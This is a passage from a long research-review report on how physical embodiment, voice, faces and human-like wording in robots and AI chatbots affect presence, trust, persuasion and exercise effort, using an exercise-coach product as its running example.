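| Engagement | 9 | 402 | −0.19 | −0.41 to 0.04 | −0.90 to 0.08 |

None of the averages differs significantly from zero. Esterwood and colleagues conclude that robots on screens and in virtual reality are viable substitutes for physical robots in research. They say this result contradicts the earlier reviews.

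One reason 41 wins out of 65 can amount to no significant difference is that counting wins leaves out the size of each experiment and the size of its effect. Suppose seven experiments with 20 people each favour the robot by 0.4 standard deviations, and three with 150 people each favour the screen by 0.1. The robot wins seven to three, but if each result is weighted by its number of participants, the robot's average advantage is only 0.02 standard deviations.

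Of the 65 experiments that Deng and her co-authors counted, 24 had fewer than 30 participants. An experiment with two groups of 15 can reliably detect only effects of about d = 1.0 or larger, though designs in which each person meets both versions can detect smaller ones. If small experiments are published mainly when the robot does better, counting published results makes the evidence look more consistent than it is. Many experiments also used several measures, which gave the robot more chances to do better on at least one.

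The reviews also covered different comparisons and outcomes. Deng's group included task performance, and some of the studies it reviewed compared a robot with something very unlike one. In one experiment, people tried to save electricity on a simulated washing machine with feedback from either a robot or a computer. Esterwood's group required similar robots in both conditions and pooled three outcomes, none of which was task performance. Both reviews could be right, because a robot could help people do a job better without seeming more human or more present.

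### What the wide interval allows

Esterwood and colleagues overstate their result when they write that the form of the robot has no impact on social presence. Their 95 per cent interval, roughly the range of true averages that fit the data, includes zero, but it also includes a d of 0.9 in one direction. That is larger than the advantage of 0.75 that robot lessons had over no lessons.

Before claiming that two bodies are equivalent, the company would have to decide what difference is too small to matter. If it would not pay for a difference below d = 0.20, it could call the robot and the screen equivalent only when the whole interval lay between −0.20 and 0.20. The interval for social presence is about three times as wide as that range, so the nine small studies could not settle the question.

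The paper does not state which side a negative number favours. Its tables label the rows by the non-physical version, so a negative number probably means that the robot on the screen or in the headset scored lower. If so, the averages for presence and engagement favour the physical robot, as the earlier reviews would predict. For social presence, the average was −0.25 (−0.57 to 0.04) against screens alone and almost exactly zero (−0.45 to 0.45) against virtual reality. These intervals overlap too much to conclude that a headset makes up for the missing body while a flat screen doesn't.

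The results also varied between studies far more than chance would explain. For social presence, the researchers attributed about 79 per cent of the variation to something other than random error, even after removing three studies as outliers. (Including them did not significantly change the result.) With studies this different, the average is a poor guide to the effect of any particular robot. A body may help a lot in some tasks and do harm in others, and the researchers recommend looking for the conditions under which it matters. They made one attempt to explain the variation in social presence, by separating screens from virtual reality, but this did not account for it.

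A 2023 meta-analysis by Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch examined how well human-like design works, and compared robots that people met in person with robots they only saw depicted. As Esterwood's group summarise it, physical robots did better on objective measures but not on people's own ratings. Esterwood's group say their own findings contradict this, because they found no significant difference in objectively measured engagement, such as gaze or time spent with the robot. But that comparison rests on five studies and its interval runs from −0.61 to 0.26, so it is too imprecise to contradict the meta-analysis.

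If Roesler and her co-authors are right, a company that chooses between bodies by asking users which coach felt more human may miss the benefit entirely. Counting the squats users do with each coach would be a better test. A small average advantage for physical robots, with large differences between tasks, fits this evidence better than a consistent advantage or none at all.

### Four speaking avatars and a chatbot

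Most companies will never consider a robot, so their choice is between text and something that talks. In a large experiment from the MIT Media Lab, *Whale You Go Green?*, Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026) randomly assigned 576 people in the United States to six groups of about 95. Four groups talked aloud about sustainable consumption with an avatar: a beluga whale, a likeness of the climate activist Greta Thunberg, a likeness of the actor Emma Watson, or an unnamed woman. A fifth group typed to a text chatbot, and a control group had no conversation. The conversations lasted at least five minutes, and all five agents had the same facts about packaging.

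Everyone did a simulated shopping task before and after, with no real purchases. The task had four pairs of products (fruit, snacks, shampoo and soap). The products in each pair cost the same, but one had less packaging. The score was the number of low-packaging choices, from zero to four. About half the participants repeated the task two months later. The table shows each group's difference from the control group, adjusted for starting scores and personal characteristics.

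| Agent | Straight after the conversation | Two months later |
|---|---|---|
| Beluga whale | +0.49 | +0.66 |
| Greta Thunberg likeness | +0.61 | +0.45 (not significant) |
| Emma Watson likeness | +0.48 | +0.29 (not significant) |
| Unnamed woman | +0.40 | +0.26 (not significant) |
| Text chatbot | +0.002 (not significant) | −0.05 (not significant) |

Straight after the conversation, all four avatar groups did better than both the control group and the chatbot group, and they did not differ significantly from one another. A gain of 0.40 to 0.61 is roughly one extra low-packaging choice for every two people. The control group also improved by 0.57 choices just from doing the task twice, which is more than half of the raw improvement in every avatar group.

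The comparison between the unnamed woman and the chatbot is the most informative because both had an ordinary, neutral identity and parallel instructions. The avatar still led by 0.40 choices (0.10 to 0.67), so the immediate effect did not require a famous or lovable character.

The experiment cannot show whether the face made the difference, because the avatar groups had a picture, a synthetic voice and a spoken conversation, while the chatbot group had only typing. The pictures were static, so the voice could well be the cause. According to the threshold model of social influence, a still figure that people know to be a program should also have little effect. Either the model is wrong about such figures, or people care so little about choosing a shampoo in a pretend shop that even a crude character can sway them. A group that heard the voice without a picture would have been more useful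 to designers than a group with a second celebrity.

The agents also differed in what they said. An automatic classifier labelled 84 per cent of the chatbot's language as prompts to reflect, compared with 72 per cent of the unnamed woman's. And participants chose between packages minutes after discussing packaging, so speaking aloud may simply have made it more obvious which answer the researchers hoped for.

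Other outcomes suggest a narrow effect. No agent changed how much participants pledged from their bonus payment to a climate cause, how willing they were to share climate information, how much they supported climate policy or how distant climate change felt to them. Only the whale improved general attitudes to green consumption relative to the control group.

The evidence for the whale's advantage two months later is weak. The whale was the only agent whose group still differed significantly from the control group, but when Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn compared it directly with the average of the other avatars, the difference of 0.33 was not significant (−0.01 to 0.66). Only 45 to 52 people per group came back. Participants could also repeat their conversation in a session between the two measurements, so the result doesn't show that the effect of one five-minute talk with the whale lasts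 two months.

The whale spoke as a victim of pollution and warming, and 22 of the 97 people who met it mentioned affected animals or the animal's point of view in their feedback. Only one person in all the other groups did. The researchers suggest, as an idea for later work, that a whale may be easier to remember when shopping for shampoo, but they did not test what people remembered.

### When text does just as well

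Speech and a face do not always help. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn cite another 2026 experiment, by Albrecht and others, on "Future You", a program in which people talk to an AI-generated version of their future self, meant to strengthen their sense of connection with that self. The text, voice and avatar versions had similar effects on the main outcomes. The result may differ from that of the shopping experiment because of the character. Users supply the material for their future self, so they may find it vivid without a picture, though nobody has tested that explanation.

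Studies of whether an agent's embodiment affects food choices have had mixed results. In a 2008 experiment by Kiesler and others, people who got health advice from a robot in the room were more likely to pick a healthy snack than people who got it from a robot on video or a screen character. In a later study in immersive virtual reality, giving the agent a body increased social presence but did not reliably change which snack people chose. Results with a physical robot may therefore not carry over to a figure in a headset.

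A physical body can also distract people from what an agent says. In *Comparing a Computer Agent with a Humanoid Robot* (Powers, Kiesler and colleagues, 2007), people had a health interview with either an on-screen agent or a robot, and those who spoke to the robot remembered less of the conversation. The researchers suggested that the robot's novelty distracted them. If that is the whole explanation, the problem should shrink as people get used to the robot, but they may still forget medication instructions it gives on the first day.

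Deng and colleagues base their advice on when an agent needs a physical body partly on a 2012 experiment by Segura and others, in which people could choose between a robot companion and its virtual double. People chose the robot more often and found it less annoying, although they did not rate it higher overall. Deng's group think an agent without a body is enough for tasks that mostly pass on information, such as running an information desk, and for tasks in which people must reveal something personal. They expect a physical body to help a companion in the home, where rapport has to last. The advice is sensible, but it comes from reasoning about a few experiments, and nobody has confirmed it by testing the same robot and the same screen character on a range of tasks.

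### Matching the body to the job

The bodies differ enough in price to change the decision. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn put the list price of their speech service at 8 cents a minute, with the language model billed separately. At that rate, speech costs about $10 per user per month for a coach that talks for ten minutes in each of three weekly sessions. Adding a still picture costs almost nothing. A robot adds the cost of a machine for every household, plus delivery, repairs and replacements.

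Testing whether the robot is worth it is also expensive. Detecting an advantage of d = 0.20 takes 392 people per group, so the company would need 392 robots, or participants would have to take turns with fewer robots over a long period. Comparing text with voice, and voice alone with voice plus an on-screen figure, would cost a tiny fraction of that, and the company should do both before it builds any hardware. It should build the robot only if it can afford a study large enough to detect the smallest advantage worth selling. For most coaches, that means starting with speech and adopting a robot only if it outperforms a good screen version with the same voice.

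The table applies the evidence to five kinds of task. The gains in the second and third rows come from measured averages, but those in the first and last rows are judgements based on little evidence.

| Task | Likely gain from a body | Cost | Signs that the choice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving information or asking private questions | Little or none, so text or voice is usually enough | Lowest for text; speech adds about 8 cents a minute | With a body, people remember less or leave personal questions unanswered |
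| Influencing a single choice on a screen | 0.4 to 0.6 choices out of four for a speaking avatar, with the picture's share unknown | Speech charges and some artwork | A voice without a picture does equally well, or real purchases don't change |
| Coaching or teaching a skill | About d = 0.20 for a robot over a virtual interface | A robot for each household or classroom, and its upkeep | Tablet users finish as many sessions and improve as much |
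| Asking in person for something tedious or unusual | Possibly more compliance with a robot in the room | A robot on site and someone to maintain it | People also obey instructions that they ought to refuse |
| Keeping someone company at home | More rapport is plausible | A robot, and possible distress if the company withdraws it | After the first weeks, people use it no more than a screen version |

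## Choosing human-like features

Once the company has chosen a body for its exercise coach, it must decide how the coach looks and sounds, whether it makes eye contact, how fast it answers, what it is called, and whether it says "I" or claims to be proud of the user. A designer can set each of these features separately. Most cost little to add, but several have made a character worse in experiments.

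The broadest evidence on robots comes from a 2021 meta-analysis in which Eileen Roesler, Dietrich Manzey and Linda Onnasch combined 187 effect sizes from 78 studies with about 6,000 people. On average, human-like design improved how people saw a robot, their attitudes towards it, and their emotional and behavioural reactions, according to TU Berlin's *Friend or Tool* (2021). But Roesler's group found no evidence that it made people feel safer around the robot or improved performance on shared tasks, so people may find a robot more intelligent and likeable without getting more work done with it.

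The consistently good results came from social settings such as care and teaching. The group's earlier experiments had shown that in industrial work, a human-like look or description could reduce trust, perhaps because it obscures the fact that the robot is a tool. An exercise coach is also partly a tool, since it counts squats. Human-like features helped most when they served the task, as when a robot's eye movements show what it is processing. A coach's eyes would serve the task if they turned to the knee it is about to correct, but not if they only blinked.

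### Average effects by feature

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to a Credible and Socially Present Robot* (Xu, Chen and You, 2023) averaged the effects of each feature separately. It covered 25 studies of social presence, with 2,498 people, and 44 studies of trust, with 4,147. The table shows the paper's correlations converted to d, assuming groups of equal size. Some studies reported only that their result was not significant. Where the table gives a range, the lower figure counts these results as zero and the higher figure leaves them out.

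| Feature made more human-like | Presence studies (people) | Effect on social presence (d) | Effect on trust (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall appearance | 4 (239) | 0.13 to 0.16 | 0.20 to 0.24 |
| Voice | 7 (1,215) | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Language | 5 (627) | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Movement | 4 (230) | 0.49 to 0.62 | 0.41 to 0.65 |
| Face, including gaze | 1 (24) | 1.92 | 0.35 to 0.58 |

The very large effect of faces on presence comes from a single study of 24 people, so designers should ignore it. The 95 per cent intervals for movement and appearance both include zero, though movement looks more promising and the threshold model also gives it more weight than appearance. Xu and colleagues conclude that movement increases presence more than voice or language does, but that conclusion depends on excluding the one movement study that reported only a non-significant result. The effects of voice and language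 are modest, but they are based on more people and their intervals exclude zero.

These results all come from questionnaires. Xu's group excluded articles that measured trust through behaviour, such as how people allocated resources. Their search ended in May 2020, so the averages predate the chatbots that most people now use.

### Face, voice, gesture and timing

A human-like face prompts users to guess at a machine's intentions, and it may also make them feel less responsible. Xu's group describe an experiment by Hinds and others in which people felt less responsible for a task when they worked with a human-like robot than with a machine-like one. Xu's group interpret this as a sign of trust, but it would be a drawback in a coach, because users have to do the squats themselves.

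Older experiments on voice often compared a human voice with an audibly synthetic one, a choice that matters less now that synthetic speech can sound natural. *Auditorily Embodied Conversational Agents* tested a more current question, whether sound can make an agent seem to be in the room. In the study, 24 people each had four three-minute conversations with an agent they could only hear. In some conversations the voice came from a particular spot in the room, and in some the agent also made incidental noises, such as typing on a laptop. Both additions increased co-presence. But the noises also lowered ratings of attention and understanding and left a worse impression of the agent, much as typing while someone is talking tends to do between people.

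Gaze and gesture can signal attention and show whose turn it is to speak. Xu's group cite a study by Kim and others in which a robot that used eye gaze put people under more moral pressure, and got more voluntary donations, than one that did not. In an earlier experiment by Xu, people who liked robots felt more social presence when the robot gestured, while people who disliked them felt more when it moved without gesturing. A company that tests its coach only on people who like robots could miss this difference.

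Timing matters most in speech. In spoken English, the average gap between turns is about 239 milliseconds, while a language model may need several seconds. Arora, Lodha and Siddharth (2026), in *Wait for It*, tested ways to fill a delay of about two seconds in virtual reality. Eighteen people talked to a figure who played their childhood friend. During the delay, he either stood idle, said something like "hmm", had a loading spinner above his head, or made a thinking gesture, such as tapping his fingers on the table. The gestures made him seem more lifelike and present than the spinner did, and the spinner made him seem less human.

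Arora and colleagues advise designers to replace progress indicators with gestures. However, their study had only 18 participants, too few to detect any but large differences, and a spinner is bound to look odd above a character who plays a childhood friend. They cite a web experiment with 360 people in which spoken fillers made an agent seem faster than a spinner did, but not reliably more likeable. A user in the middle of a squat may care more about whether the virtual coach is still counting, which a plain indicator would show.

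### Names, backstories and warmth

A text chatbot has no face or voice, so its designer works with a name, an icon, the timing of replies and the wording. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) first asked 1,100 people in ten countries what had made a chatbot seem human or not. People mostly mentioned the flow of the conversation (32 per cent), whether it understood their point of view (24 per cent) and its speed (23 per cent). Fewer than 0.5 per cent mentioned consciousness, yet 75 per cent rated the chatbot as conscious when asked about it directly on a rating scale. Questionnaires can suggest ideas to people, which is one more reason for the company to rely on behaviour.

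In a second experiment, 2,400 people in six countries chatted with versions of GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The researchers varied two sets of features independently. One set gave the chatbot a human name and icon, an informal tone, and replies that varied in speed and length. The other made it warm by having it express empathy and ask friendly follow-up questions. The first set raised ratings of human-likeness by 0.20 points on a five-point scale and the second by 0.18. Together they raised ratings by 0.39 points, about the sum of their separate effects.

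People also wrote more to the most human-like version of the chatbot than to the least (d = 0.25), but they did not trust it more. In a game with real incentives, they entrusted both versions with practically the same number of points out of 100 (d = 0.002), and further tests ruled out a difference as large as d = 0.20. Ratings of the chatbot's competence and intelligence did not change either, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that seeming human builds trust only when people also think the system is capable.

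The conversations lasted about four or five minutes and covered everyday topics such as food, so the result may not extend to a coach that advises on an injury. It may also hide differences between countries. In Brazil, human-like features increased self-reported trust and the wish to use AI again. In Japan, a human name and informal style without warmth reduced both. Each version had only about 100 participants per country, so these findings justify only testing in each market before launch.

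The name's own effect is unknown because it came with an icon, a tone and a timing pattern. There is also little evidence for using backstories. In the packaging experiment from the MIT Media Lab, a whale, two celebrities and an unnamed woman had similar effects straight after the conversation. A label that makes users think they are talking to a human has a stronger effect. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) found that AI-written messages created more closeness than human ones only when participants thought a human had written them.

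Products usually combine several human-like features. In *Automated social presence in artificial agents*, Juquelier, Hazée and colleagues (2026) looked across 165 studies with 54,917 people for combinations linked to social presence. They classified agents by three capabilities (what the agent knows about, whether people speak or type to it, and how flexibly it can interact) and three signs of identity (appearance, name and female gender). Several different combinations were linked to social presence, so a designer can probably make up for one missing feature with another. The agents also differed in other ways, though, so these combinations still need to be tested in experiments.

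Juquelier and colleagues found that social presence was associated with customer satisfaction and loyalty, and less strongly with psychological well-being. Its effects were weaker in emotionally charged encounters and in long-term ones. A coach meets its users three times a week for months, and some of them will be discouraged, so results from a short, cheerful laboratory session will probably overstate how much a human-like feature helps them.

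### When looks suggest abilities that are missing

Users infer what an agent can do from its human-like features. If a coaching agent has eyes, they may assume it can see them, and if it speaks like a person, they may expect to be able to interrupt it. An expectation mismatch arises when the agent cannot do what these features suggest.

In 2003, Nowak and Biocca found that any picture of a conversation partner increased social presence compared with no picture. But, as Arora and colleagues recount, people felt more presence with a less human-like picture than with a very human-like one. The usual explanation is that the realistic picture raised expectations that the partner's behaviour then failed to meet. This is inferred from the ratings, which could have other explanations, such as dislike of the particular picture. Xu's group describe a more direct test of mismatch, in which people disclosed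 less private information to an agent when only its face or only its voice was human-like than when the two matched. A machine-like face may therefore work better with a machine-like voice than with a human one.

The roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed a related idea, the uncanny valley, in 1970. He suggested that people like robots more as the robots become more human-like, until they are almost but not quite human. Liking then drops sharply and recovers only when a robot is indistinguishable from a person. Mori based his graph of this relationship on personal experience and conjecture.

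The meta-analysis *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley* (2022) tested Mori's graph with 131 ratings of real robots from 49 studies and 3,556 people. Liking rose with human-likeness and then levelled off. It didn't drop, but almost no robots had an average human-likeness rating above 3.5 out of 5, where Mori expected the drop. A third of the ratings were of NAO, which is clearly a robot. The valley could therefore exist even though these studies didn't find it. The levelling-off is also uncertain, because it lies in the part of the scale with the fewest robots.

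Human-likeness explained only about 5 per cent of the differences in liking between samples, within the range the studies covered. Robots that moved seemed more human-like than static ones but were no more likeable. Robots that talked or made sounds were slightly more likeable than silent ones.

The two ideas lead to different decisions about giving the coach a realistic face. If expectation mismatch is the problem, the face becomes safer as the software improves, and language models have already greatly reduced the mismatch in conversation. If Mori was right, an almost perfect face will put people off however well the coach talks. Current evidence doesn't show which idea is right, but it gives the company no reason to pay for realism, because gains in liking level off well before a face looks realistic.

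### When wording alone creates the character

A language model can seem like a person even without a picture or name. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) measured how often four models from 2024 showed 14 human-like behaviours, including expressing empathy, claiming to have a body and using the word "I". Another model played the user in 960 five-turn conversations with each. For nine of the behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the opening turn, so a test of single replies would miss much of what users see. A human-like reply also made another more likely in the next turn. The behaviours were most frequent in friendship and life-coaching conversations, which is worrying for anyone building a coach.

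Ibrahim's group then tested how the behaviours affect real people. They had 1,101 participants talk for 10 to 20 minutes with one of two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro, one instructed to show many of the behaviours and the other to show few. On average, participants rated the first version's human-likeness 4 out of 5 and the second's 3.25. Instructions alone can therefore make a model seem much less human. The gap is about twice the one that Schimmelpfennig's group found, perhaps because that group did not allow its chatbot to claim feelings or a body, though the two groups also used different rating scales.

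The wording can also change as a user becomes attached. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) had a model play users such as a recently widowed retiree who opens with small talk. Over up to 12 turns, the simulated user increasingly treated the chatbot as a person, grew attached to it, and came to depend on it. Of eight models available in April 2026, six encouraged this significantly more than in control conversations. Models from the same provider behaved more alike than models from different providers, so training choices probably matter more than model size.

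These figures come from the researchers' main automatic judge, a language model. A second judge ranked the 800 conversations similarly (a correlation of 0.80), but the two judges led to opposite conclusions in 10 of 24 planned comparisons. When Singh and colleagues looked at one model at a time, the correlation averaged only 0.47. This weaker agreement matters to a company comparing two scripts for its coach, because both scripts will usually run on the same model. The company should also have people rate a sample of the conversations.

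Users may want less warmth than designers assume. In *CompanionSim*, Anthis, Díaz and Shelby (2026) generated 2,240 conversations in which a chatbot showed either a particular companion-like behaviour, such as validating the user's feelings or claiming a relationship, or none. In experiments with 628 Americans and then 3,646 people in four countries, companion-like behaviour made readers like and trust the chatbot less. In the larger experiment, it also made the chatbot seem less human. However, the participants were reading other people's conversations, and someone who has just failed to finish a workout may welcome reassurance that a bystander finds cloying.

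*HumT DumT* (2025) found a similar preference for less human-like language in more than 400,000 examples from datasets of how people use and rate models. Participants in its user study felt that pleasantries such as "happy to help" made answers longer and less informative. In Schimmelpfennig's first study, by contrast, 76 per cent of people said they would like a more human-like AI than the one they had just used. People may like the idea of a human-like assistant more than the extra sentences it produces, so letting them choose between two actual replies is a better test than asking them what they want.

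*HumT DumT* trained a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers to reduce its human-like tone, and the model's performance did not suffer. Editing the wording takes less work, but the evidence for particular edits is thin. In *Dehumanizing Machines*, Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues (2025) found 11 papers that proposed such changes, but only five had tested whether the changes made the text seem less human. They also asked 350 people to rewrite chatbot replies to sound less human. At least one person saw something human-like in about 80 per cent of the replies, and someone took "Confidence: 100%" as a sign of sentience.

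The company should therefore concentrate on removing false claims, since it has no hope of removing every trace of humanity from the coach. "You did 12 squats, two more than on Monday" is friendly enough, and the coach can back it up. "I'm so proud of you, I know how hard that was" implies that the coach feels pride and knows the effort from experience, which it has no basis for claiming.

### Adding features one at a time

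The company should begin by listing what a user could reasonably conclude from each feature it is considering, and drop any feature that suggests an ability the coach lacks. For a few common features, the list might look like this:

| Feature | What the user may conclude | Drop it unless the coach can |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes that follow the user | It can see how she moves | Track her posture with a camera |
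| "I remember your knee" | It has adapted the exercises | Store the injury and change the programme |
| Fast, natural speech | She can interrupt it | Stop at once and respond to her |
| "I'm worried about you" | Someone will help if she gets hurt | Alert a person who can act |

The company then uses the plainest version that works as the control condition. It adds one feature, randomly assigns users to the coach with or without it, and compares how many sessions they finish in the second month. Detecting a gain of one session a month takes about 251 people per group, based on the figures used earlier. If the feature improves only the ratings, the company removes it.

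The company can test all five features in one experiment instead of five by switching each feature on or off at random for every user, as Schimmelpfennig's group did with their two sets. About 502 people would be enough for all five, because every comparison uses everyone. This works best if the features do not change each other's effects much, as was the case for human-likeness in that experiment. Even if all five features were useless, there would be about a one-in-eight chance that at least one would appear to help at the usual 5 per cent threshold. The company should therefore repeat the experiment with any feature that seems to work before paying to build it into every coach.

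## Encouraging effort in exercise, study and treatment

A user of the exercise coach has done eight of her ten planned squats and is slowing down. Whether the coach should speak now, and what it should say, depends on why company would make her work harder. Psychologists have suggested several explanations, each with a testable prediction.

| Route | What should happen if it works | A test |
|---|---|---|
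| Being watched | People do more of an easy exercise but get worse at a difficult one | Tell half the users that the coach's camera is off, and compare easy and new exercises |
| Accountability for a stated plan | People carry out more of a plan if they expect a question about it | Have everyone write a plan, and tell half that the coach will ask about it on Friday |
| Praise and feedback | Confidence rises first, and then people attempt more | Compare accurate comments on each set with an equal number of generic compliments |
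| A role model | People try harder after seeing someone like themselves succeed | Have the character do the exercise for half the users and only describe it to the rest |
| Köhler effect | The weaker member of a team works harder, but only if the team's result depends on that member | Keep the partner the same and change only the scoring, from individual to joint |

Most products encourage effort in several ways at once. A robot that squats beside the user, counts aloud and says "well done" is demonstrating the exercise, watching the user and giving praise. If its users do more squats, it is unclear which of the three helped.

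### What health robots have tried

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Persuasive Social Robots for Health Behavior Change*, reviewed 39 studies of robots that promoted healthy behaviour. Exercise was the target in 22 of them and diet in nine, while only two dealt with medication. The reviewers, at Eindhoven University of Technology, counted how often the robots used each strategy:

| Strategy | Studies (of 39) |
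|---|---|
| Feedback on performance | 23, of which 20 used praise |
| Step-by-step instructions | 19 |
| Demonstrating the exercise | 13 |
| Explaining the effects on health | 12 |
| Asking the user to set a goal | 5 |
| Helping users track their own behaviour | 2 |
| Letting users compare themselves with the robot | 1 |
| Working with the user towards a shared result | 1 |

Designers have relied on praise and demonstration, and have barely tried the comparison and teamwork that the Köhler effect depends on. Accountability is also rare. In one six-week study, a robot contacted caregivers over Skype when people missed their medication, but a review found no robot that used commitments to other people as a strategy. The reviewers suspect that goals and tracking are rare because many robots have no screen to show them on. A phone could handle the tracking while the robot talks to the user.

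These counts show what is popular but not what works. Nineteen of the studies compared versions of a robot with each other, and eight had no comparison group.

Very few of the studies could have detected a lasting change. People met the robot only once in 14 of the 18 laboratory studies and in 11 of the 20 field studies. The longest project ran for three to six months in a rehabilitation centre. About half of the studies asked people how motivated they felt, often with a single question. So when a manufacturer cites "studies showing that robots motivate exercise", those studies usually measured how people responded to a single session with an unfamiliar robot.

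### Praise that the user can check

The usual reason to expect praise to work is the psychologist Albert Bandura's argument that people try harder at things they believe they can do, a belief he called self-efficacy. *Navigating the design of simulated exercising peers* (Silacci, Cherubini and Caon, 2025) lists its four sources: succeeding oneself, watching peers succeed, hearing encouragement, and reading one's own body and mood. Praise is encouragement, but praise for something the user has just done also draws on her own success, which is harder for her to dismiss. The theory has a mixed record with exercise, which is partly why Silacci and his co-authors chose a different one for their own work.

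One of the best-known exercise robots is Bandit, which Juan Fasola and Maja Matarić developed at the University of Southern California. It showed older adults arm exercises to copy, told them when to raise an arm higher, and reassured them when they failed. In one comparison, a sociable version of the robot praised users, called them by name, joked and showed empathy, while a plain version gave only scores and help. *Robotic Versus Human Coaches for Active Aging* (Čaić, Avelino and colleagues, 2019) reports that users thought the sociable version was the better companion and the better coach. This result concerns users' opinions and doesn't show that they exercised more. It also can't separate the effect of the praise from the effect of the jokes.

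Čaić's group ran an experiment in 2017 with 58 people, mostly in their seventies and eighties, at five care centres. Each person played a game in which they moved sideways or swung an arm to hit a ball projected on the floor. A human coached 22 of them, and Vizzy, a wheeled robot 1.3 metres tall, coached the other 36. A hidden operator selected Vizzy's lines. Both coaches used the same sentences to explain the game and encourage the players.

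People rated the human coach as warmer than the robot (4.82 against 4.45 out of 5) and more competent (4.84 against 4.50). They also enjoyed the game more with the human (6.83 against 6.50 out of 7) and thought it did them more good (6.40 against 5.56). The last difference is fairly large, at about d = 0.7. However, the human coach worked at two of the centres and the robot at the other three, so differences between the centres could explain some of it. People played for about eight minutes on average. Čaić's group did not report whether they played longer with one coach than the other, which an exercise company would most want to know.

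The interviews are more useful for writing a robot coach's script. An 84-year-old woman said the robot's constant "Excellent" motivated her. An 81-year-old woman couldn't tell whether she was moving correctly, and she discounted the same word because "those are the words it has inside". Her objection is a good test of empty praise, because she couldn't learn anything from "Excellent" if the robot would have said it whatever she did.

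Empty praise can still make a coach popular, as random compliments did for a computer in Nass's experiments, so a company that tracks only ratings may never notice the problem. In the care centres, people who saw their coach as more competent also thought the exercise did them more good. After accounting for competence, warmth made no reliable difference to that judgement. These are only correlations, but they suggest improving a coach's ability to tell a good squat from a bad one before spending money on a kinder voice.

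### A partner who is slightly better

When two people hold a plank and their team's score is the time at which the first of them drops, the score depends entirely on the weaker person, who tends to hold on longer than they would alone. This is called the Köhler effect, after the psychologist Otto Köhler.

*Effects of the Interactive Features of Virtual Partner on Individual Exercise Level* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes two reasons why a weaker person works harder alongside a stronger partner: they feel indispensable, and they compare themselves with someone better. In experiments with planks and exercise bikes, Deborah Feltz and others showed that a software partner can produce this effect. The partner didn't need to look at the user. It faced the user in only one of the five plank exercises, and it always had its back turned on the bike. People worked harder but didn't enjoy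 the exercise more, and some of the cyclists thought they would need longer workouts before they felt like part of a team.

Wang's group tested which features of an exercise partner matter. Forty male students who did not exercise regularly did squats in front of a large screen in eight sessions, at least two days apart. A man on the screen either squatted along or stood still, and either watched the student or looked away. In half the sessions, the screen also showed a score for him that was always somewhat ahead of the student's. The students stopped when their effort reached 15 on the Borg scale, which runs from 6 (no effort) to 20 (maximum effort).

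Participants did an average of 78.0 squats when the partner squatted with them and 73.8 when he stood still, a difference of about 6 per cent. Displaying his score lowered the average from 77.2 squats to 74.5. Participants did the fewest squats, 71.8, when the partner stood still while his score climbed.

The students had no joint result to protect, so the score result is compatible with Feltz. They could see that they were losing and could do nothing to change that or help a team. The experiment therefore tested comparison without indispensability, and on these numbers comparison alone does slight harm. In interviews, students said that overtaking the partner would have given them a sense of achievement. Designers who want the Köhler effect should therefore use a joint score and let the user catch up with the partner.

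The moving partner may have helped by acting as a role model, but students may also have simply imitated it or squatted faster. The researchers asked about effort only every two minutes, so a student who squatted faster could do more squats before the next question.

Being watched had no reliable overall effect. Students did slightly fewer squats when the partner looked at them (about 75.4 against 76.4), although the paper's abstract reports that his gaze raised exercise levels. His gaze raised their enjoyment of the session from 3.55 to 3.91 out of 7, though some students said that his blank stare made them nervous. The theory predicts that an audience helps with easy tasks and hinders difficult ones, and Wang's group suggest that squats may have been difficult for these students. That may be right, but if researchers decide how difficult a task was only after seeing the result, no result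 can count against the theory.

The experiment compared only different kinds of partner. Nobody squatted alone, so it doesn't show whether even the best partner is better than having no partner.

Potential users may want a partner more than an instructor. Silacci's group asked 16 university students to design their ideal exercise agent, and the students mostly imagined a peer who shares the effort, with each caring for the other. They preferred an animal or a cyborg to a human-like figure because they disliked the idea of mistaking a program for a person. Sixteen students are too few to represent all potential users, but an animal character that does squats would be easy to try.

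### Making a plan with a chatbot

Accountability requires a plan. Research on goals favours specific, challenging targets together with if-then plans, which psychologists call implementation intentions, such as "If I have put the kettle on after work, I do ten squats". People often need help writing good plans, and Schimpf and colleagues compared five chatbots that gave increasing amounts of help.

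The 543 participants, all recruited in the United Kingdom, spent 10 to 15 minutes on their own phones working on goals that ranged from running a marathon to learning Python. The simplest chatbot explained what makes a good goal and a good plan, then collected the answers like a form. A scripted guide without a language model took people through the choices one at a time. A third version added three examples that a language model tailored to the person's goal. A fourth gave feedback instead of examples, and asked for missing details, such as a date, until the answer was complete. The fifth combined all these features. Two coders rated the goals and plans from 0 to 4, and the participants rated the rest.

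| Chatbot | Specific goal | Quality of plan | Social presence | Commitment | Intention to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form | 2.15 | 0.85 | 3.76 | 4.22 | 5.87 |
| Scripted guide | 2.74 | 2.11 | 3.81 | 4.06 | 5.56 |
| Guide with examples | 2.63 | 1.79 | 4.18 | 3.93 | 5.52 |
| Guide with feedback | 3.41 | 3.29 | 4.25 | 3.96 | 5.36 |
| All three | 3.62 | 3.24 | 4.34 | 3.96 | 5.22 |

The scripted guide more than doubled the quality of people's plans but barely changed social presence, so people don't need to feel accompanied to plan well. Feedback brought the other large improvement, while the tailored examples added nothing by themselves.

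All three language-model versions showed the small indirect gain in commitment through social presence described earlier, but their other effects outweighed it. Intention to act was significantly lower with the full chatbot than with the form, by about half a standard deviation. Schimpf's group warn that working out a goal with a chatbot may reduce people's intention to act on it.

The researchers suggest that intention may have fallen because a detailed plan shows people how much work is involved, and because people may feel the chatbot has taken over a goal that used to be theirs. Lower intention might even be good if some people learned in ten minutes that the goal didn't suit them, before paying for a gym membership. The answers also varied more with the full chatbot (a standard deviation of 1.43, compared with 0.98), which suggests that some people lost a lot of enthusiasm while others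 lost none.

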